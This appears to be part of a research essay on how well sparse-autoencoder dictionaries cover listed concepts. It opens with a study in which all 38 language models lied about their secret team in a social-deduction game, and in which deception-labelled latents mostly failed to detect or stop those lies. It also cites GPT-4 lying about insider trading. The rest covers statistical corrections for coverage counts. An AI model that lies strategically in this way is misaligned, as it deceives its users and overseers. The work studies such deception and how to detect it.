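The most worrying failures in these tests concern deception. *The Secret Agenda* describes a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players secretly belong to opposing teams. The model reads a transcript of five invented rounds and learns that it is the hidden leader of one team. In the sixth round, other players ask it directly which team it is on. Telling the truth would probably lose it the game, and all 38 models tested lied at least once.

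The researchers found candidate latents by searching the labels of a Gemma dictionary for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". They then ran texts containing lies through the model and checked which latents fired.

| Label | Result |
|---|---|
| "deception and betrayal" | silent on most lies |
| "deception and manipulation" | silent on most lies |
| falsehoods in political speech | silent on most lies |
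| misinformation in news contexts | silent on most lies |
| secrecy in interactions | fired reliably |

The simplest reading is that these labels describe text about deception. A latent could fire on a news report about a fraud but not when a player falsely says "I am a Liberal", because nothing in that sentence mentions deception. The labels would then be accurate for the texts shown to the explainer, but it would be a mistake to expect the latents to detect lying.

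The other explanation is that no single latent represents lying, because the model represents it across many latents or in a form the dictionary doesn't capture. In that case, a better label would not help. *The Secret Agenda* leaves both possibilities open.

The steering experiments do not settle the question. The researchers turned more than 100 latents of Llama 3.3 70B up and down, including many labelled for deception, and the model continued to lie. Turning down a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the method worked for at least some topics. Suppressing three latents together occasionally prevented lying, but made the output much less coherent. Turning up a latent for people falling for trickery caused lies on prompts that otherwise produced none. Most of these results would be expected if the latents represent only the topic of deception, but also if lying is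 spread over many latents.

A second experiment provides little evidence that lying is spread out. Using all of an SAE's activations together, without labels, the researchers separated responses that carried out insider trades from responses that refused. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns", so they could be responding to the trade itself rather than to deception.

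*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) switched off parts of a model one at a time and found components whose removal reliably prevented lies. This is some evidence that lying is localized enough to find. However, the components are not SAE latents, so a dictionary could still lack a latent for lying.

The evidence from the game is also limited. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and the paper reports that the latents were inactive in "most" examples without giving a rate. An appendix describes two of the reportedly inactive latents as "consistently flagged". This may refer to the label search, but it could also mean that the latents activated, which would contradict the main result. Some of the other texts came from an earlier study in which GPT-4 lied about insider trading. Gemma only read those lies, so its latents may behave differently when Gemma itself lies.

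The same caution applies to the secrecy latent. The game's instructions are full of secret roles and hidden loyalties, so the latent might fire whether or not the model lies. Measuring the latent on honest answers to the same prompt would test this. If it fires equally strongly on lies and honest answers, its AUROC for lying is 0.5, even if it fires on every lie.

A better test would use three sets of text: lies that do not mention deception, honest answers to the same questions, and honest passages about deception. A latent that separates the passages from the honest answers, but not the lies from the honest answers, represents deception as a topic. It is a correct match only if the listed concept is that topic rather than lying.

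## Estimating coverage from imperfect matches

Testing every listed concept on text is slow, but a sample is enough to estimate how often the search goes wrong. A researcher can then use those error rates to correct the count of matches and estimate how much of the list the dictionary contains.

### From counted coverage to true coverage

Let $\pi$ be the true coverage. The miss rate $m$ is the chance that a concept in the dictionary gets no match, and the false-match rate $f$ is the chance that an absent concept gets one. The share of the list that gets a match is then

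$$p = \pi(1 - m) + (1 - \pi)f$$

The first term covers the present concepts that the search finds, and the second covers the absent concepts that it matches anyway. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{1 - m - f}$$

The formula corrects the total but not the individual matches, since a present concept matched to the wrong latent still counts correctly.

Suppose a search matches 620 of 1,000 concepts. The same count fits very different dictionaries:

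| True coverage | $f$ | $m$ | Present and matched | Absent but matched | Present but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 380 | 240 | 20 |
| 65% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 549 | 71 | 97 |
| 77% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 540 | 80 | 231 |

The correction comes from medicine. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and derived the correction. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models that grade answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula. In a coverage count, each concept corresponds to a patient, and the search and judge together correspond to the test.

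Lee and colleagues also show that, in the notation used here, the raw count is too high when true coverage is below $f/(f+m)$ and too low when it is above. With the rates in the second row, this threshold is 57%. A list with 10% true coverage would have a raw count of 27%, and one with 90% would have a raw count of 79%, so raw counts understate the difference between easy and hard lists.

### When the correction fails

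The formula needs $1 - m - f$, known as Youden's J, to be well above zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J before trusting any corrected figure. In the first row of the table, J is 0.55, and raising $m$ by 0.05 moves the estimate from 40% to 44%. In the third row, J is 0.35, and the same change moves the estimate from 77% to 90%.

When $m$ and $f$ are equal, the count contains no information about coverage. In the toy dictionary from the first section, the word search matched one of the two present concepts and one of the two absent ones, so $m$ and $f$ were both 0.5 and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

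*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate can also be negative if the counted share is below the false-match rate. With $m = 0.15$ and $f = 0.20$, a count of 15% gives −8%. This could be due to chance, or the researcher may have measured $f$ on concepts that attract more false matches than those on this list. Reporting the estimate as zero would hide these possible errors.

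A very low count is hard to interpret if the search misses most of what is there. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes language-model judges that look for faults in automated customer transactions and catch only about a fifth of the fault patterns. In one setting the judge reported no faults, and the paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives no information about the true rate. Similarly, if a dictionary has latents for five of 50 safety concepts and the search independently misses each with a probability of 80%, there is a 33% chance that it finds none of the five.

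### Auditing a sample

To measure the errors, the researcher tests random samples of the matched and unmatched concepts on labelled text, for example 100 of the 620 matched concepts and 100 of the 380 unmatched ones.

| Group | Concepts | Tested | Present in the dictionary | Estimated total present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 620 | 100 | 78 | 484 |
| Unmatched | 380 | 100 | 21 | 80 |

Estimated coverage is

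$$0.62 \times 0.78 + 0.38 \times 0.21 = 0.563$$

or about 56%. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.62^2 \cdot \frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{100} + 0.38^2 \cdot \frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{100}} = 0.030$$

That is 3 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 50% to 62%.

The search improves this estimate only slightly. Testing 200 concepts chosen at random from the whole list, without any search, would give a standard error of 3.5 points, and testing about 270 would reduce it to 3. The search therefore saves roughly a quarter of the testing for someone who wants only the coverage figure. Its main benefit is that it also finds latents to study.

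The audit also gives the two error rates, but its results need weighting first because it tested 26% of the unmatched concepts and only 16% of the matched ones. Without weighting, the miss rate appears to be 21% (21 of the 99 concepts that proved present had no match) and the false-match rate 22% (22 of the 101 that proved absent had a match). The first rate is too high and the second too low, so the formula gives 71% coverage, which is far too high. Weighting each group by its size gives $m = 0.14$ and $f = 0.31$, and the formula then gives 56% again.

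### Using the audit for another list

A researcher who has audited one list may want to reuse the results for a second. Lee and colleagues compare several ways of doing this and show that it matters which quantities stay the same. One option is to assume that 78% of the new list's matched concepts and 21% of its unmatched ones are present, as on the first list. The other is to assume that $m$ and $f$ stay the same.

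Suppose the dictionary contains only 20% of the concepts on the new list, and the search makes errors at the same rates as before. The search would match 42% of the concepts. The first method would estimate coverage at 45%, because it assumes that matches are as likely to be correct as they were on the old list. But the new list has many more concepts that are missing from the dictionary, so a larger share of its matches is false. The second method gives the correct 20%.

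The second method needs a fairly accurate search. Lee and colleagues compared using human labels to measure a judge's errors with using them to estimate the answer directly. If the judge's two error rates are equal, measuring errors is better only if both rates are below about 15%, even in the most favourable case, where the true share is one half. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from competing language models, was accurate enough.

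### Why absence is harder to establish

One latent that passes the test is enough to show that a concept is present, but to show that it is absent, the auditor has to rule out every latent in the dictionary. If the concept has no match, the auditor also has no candidate to start from. A practical approach is to rank all the latents by how well they separate labelled texts, as in AxBench's second rule, and then test the best few on new texts.

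Testing on new texts guards against choosing a latent that did well by luck. A latent that scored ten positive and ten negative texts at random would separate them perfectly about once in 185,000 tries. With 65,536 such latents, the chance that at least one would do so is still 30%. Real latents don't score texts at random, but the best-scoring of many thousands will usually look better than it is.

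More often, the auditor will probably overlook a latent, for example because the latent responds to a kind of text that the test doesn't include. If the auditor finds only 70% of the latents for unmatched concepts, the true figure is 30 in 100 instead of 21, and coverage is 60% instead of 56%. The standard error does not account for this mistake.

Matched concepts need the same thorough search, because if the matched latent fails, another latent may still represent the concept. Suppose eight of the 78 present concepts are represented only by a latent other than the one matched. An auditor who tested only the matched latents would count 70 concepts as present and estimate coverage at 51%.

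Auditors also differ in strictness. The three experts in *DECODE* had pairwise kappas of 0.48 to 0.66, and disagreed mainly about how strictly to separate well-explained latents from those with no coherent pattern. Their task was different from testing a concept on labelled text, but a stricter auditor could easily change a coverage estimate. If the auditor passed 68 matched and 15 unmatched concepts instead of 78 and 21, the estimate would fall from 56% to 48%, or by more than two standard errors. Fixing the pass mark before the audit prevents auditors from changing their standard partway through, but the choice of pass mark still affects the estimate.

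### Rare and common concepts

A pair of error rates that is correct for a whole list can be badly wrong for parts of it. Common names are more likely to appear in explanations of unrelated latents, which raises $f$. Explanations for rare concepts are more likely to name only a broader class, which raises $m$. The table shows an invented list of half common and half rare concepts.

| Concepts | True coverage | $m$ | $f$ | Counted | Corrected with the whole list's rates |
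|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 common | 90% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 91% | 103% |
| 500 rare | 20% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 20% | 7% |
| All 1,000 | 55% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 55% | 55% |

The uncorrected count happens to be right for the whole list and for the rare half. Correcting the rare half with the whole list's error rates cuts its estimated coverage from the correct 20% to 7%, and the same correction puts the common half above 100%, which is impossible. A researcher who used these rates on a new list of rare concepts would make the same mistake, but without an estimate above 100% to reveal it.

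It is therefore better to audit rare and common concepts separately. A natural dividing point is the frequency at which Templeton and colleagues found that a concept had an even chance of having a latent, about one mention per $N$ tokens for a dictionary with $N$ latents in use. With 200 tests, each of the four groups (common or rare, matched or unmatched) gets only 50, so the separate estimates for common and rare concepts are less precise.

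*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, makes the same assumption. It used a language model to judge which of 65,704 pairs from different reviewers were similar, then corrected the totals with the Rogan–Gladen formula. On labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The labelled set contained no pairs from two human reviewers, and the study acknowledges that applying the rates to such pairs is plausible but untested.

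### Moving the threshold

A higher similarity threshold reduces false matches and increases misses. These invented rates continue the audit example, with true coverage fixed at 56%:

| Threshold | $m$ | $f$ | Counted coverage | $1 - m - f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 85% | 0.26 |
| 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 74% | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 62% | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 48% | 0.58 |
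| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 34% | 0.48 |

The count falls from 85% to 34% although the dictionary doesn't change. Somewhere between 0.50 and 0.55, the count is correct because misses and false matches cancel out. A researcher can't find that point from the counts alone, because they fall steadily through it.

A sweep like this is still a useful check. If a paper claims that a dictionary covers more than half of a list, but the count drops below half when the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the claim depends on an arbitrary setting.

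An audit makes the sweep much more informative with almost no extra work. Once the researcher knows which of the 200 tested concepts are present, they can compute $m$ and $f$ at every threshold from the similarity scores, using the same weighting as before. The corrected estimates should then agree closely, but this is weak confirmation because they all come from the same 200 tests. The researcher can also choose the threshold with the largest $1 - m - f$, here 0.55. To avoid overstating how well the search works, they can choose the threshold on half of the tested concepts and measure the error rates on the other half.

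Filtering the explanations has a similar effect to raising the threshold. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) had one language model name 11,082 latents from their activity on clinical-trial documents. A second model used each name to predict which passages activated the latent. Shen kept only the 1,772 names whose predictions had a Matthews correlation of at least 0.7 with the actual activity, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A search limited to those names would probably make far fewer false matches, but it would miss any concept whose only latent was among the other 9,310.

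### Comparing two dictionaries

Different explainers can make one dictionary appear to cover more than another when it covers less. Suppose dictionary A has short, general explanations, which give $m = 0.30$ and $f = 0.10$. Dictionary B has long explanations full of examples, which give $m = 0.10$ and $f = 0.30$. A contains 60% of the list and B contains 50%, but the search matches 46% of the list in A and 60% in B.

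Correcting A and B with the same pair of error rates increases B's false advantage. With the average rates, 0.20 and 0.20, the corrected figures are 43% for A and 67% for B, and the gap grows from 14 points to 23. It grows because the formula divides the whole difference by $1 - m - f$, including the part that comes from the explainers.

Fiedler found the same failure in real data. Two language models answered biology questions, and the first was 4.8 points more accurate. When Fiedler corrected the judges' grades with shared error rates, the first model appeared to be 33 points worse according to one judge and 22 points worse according to the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Without correction, it appeared to be 12 to 13 points worse. Another estimator, which used separate labelled answers for each model, correctly put the first model ahead, but by 13 to 15 points.

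A fair comparison therefore needs the same explainer, excerpt selection, prompt, list, search and judge for both dictionaries. Van der Ben and colleagues found that, for one model, the choice of corpus accounted for 50% of the variation in detection scores and the design of the SAE for at most 11%. Their results concern explanation scores, but the same choices also determine the text searched when estimating coverage.

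Each dictionary needs its own audit, because error rates can differ even when the methods are identical. For example, a larger dictionary gives more chances of an accidental match. With two independent audits like the one above, the difference between the dictionaries would have a standard error of about 4 points, so a gap of less than 8 points would be inconclusive. Testing the same concepts in both dictionaries would usually reduce the standard error, because a difficult concept tends to be difficult in both.

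### What a published count should state

van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for explanation scores, covering the corpus, the selection of excerpts, the number of random draws, the explainer's version and at least one measure of stability. Fiedler proposes one for judges, which includes whether the result is corrected, the judge's error rates, and what the confidence interval takes into account. A coverage count needs most of both, along with details of the list and the search.

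| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Concept list | source, size, definitions, how common the concepts are, and any changes after the first search |
| Explainer | model and version, prompt, corpus, choice of excerpts, and the number of latents without an explanation |
| Search method | words or embeddings, the embedding model, the form of the query, the number of candidates kept, and the date |
| Threshold | its value, how the researcher chose it, and the counts at nearby values |
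| Match rule | whether broader, narrower or partial descriptions count |
| Judge | person or model, instructions, and agreement with a second judge |
| Audit | numbers tested in each group, the pass mark, how auditors looked for overlooked latents, $m$, $f$ and the interval |

The result for this section's example could read: "The search matched 62% of the 1,000 concepts at a threshold of 0.50. After auditing 100 matched and 100 unmatched concepts, we estimate that the dictionary contains 56% of the listed concepts (95% interval 50% to 62%), with a miss rate of 14% and a false-match rate of 31%." If $1 - m - f$ is small, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable answer.
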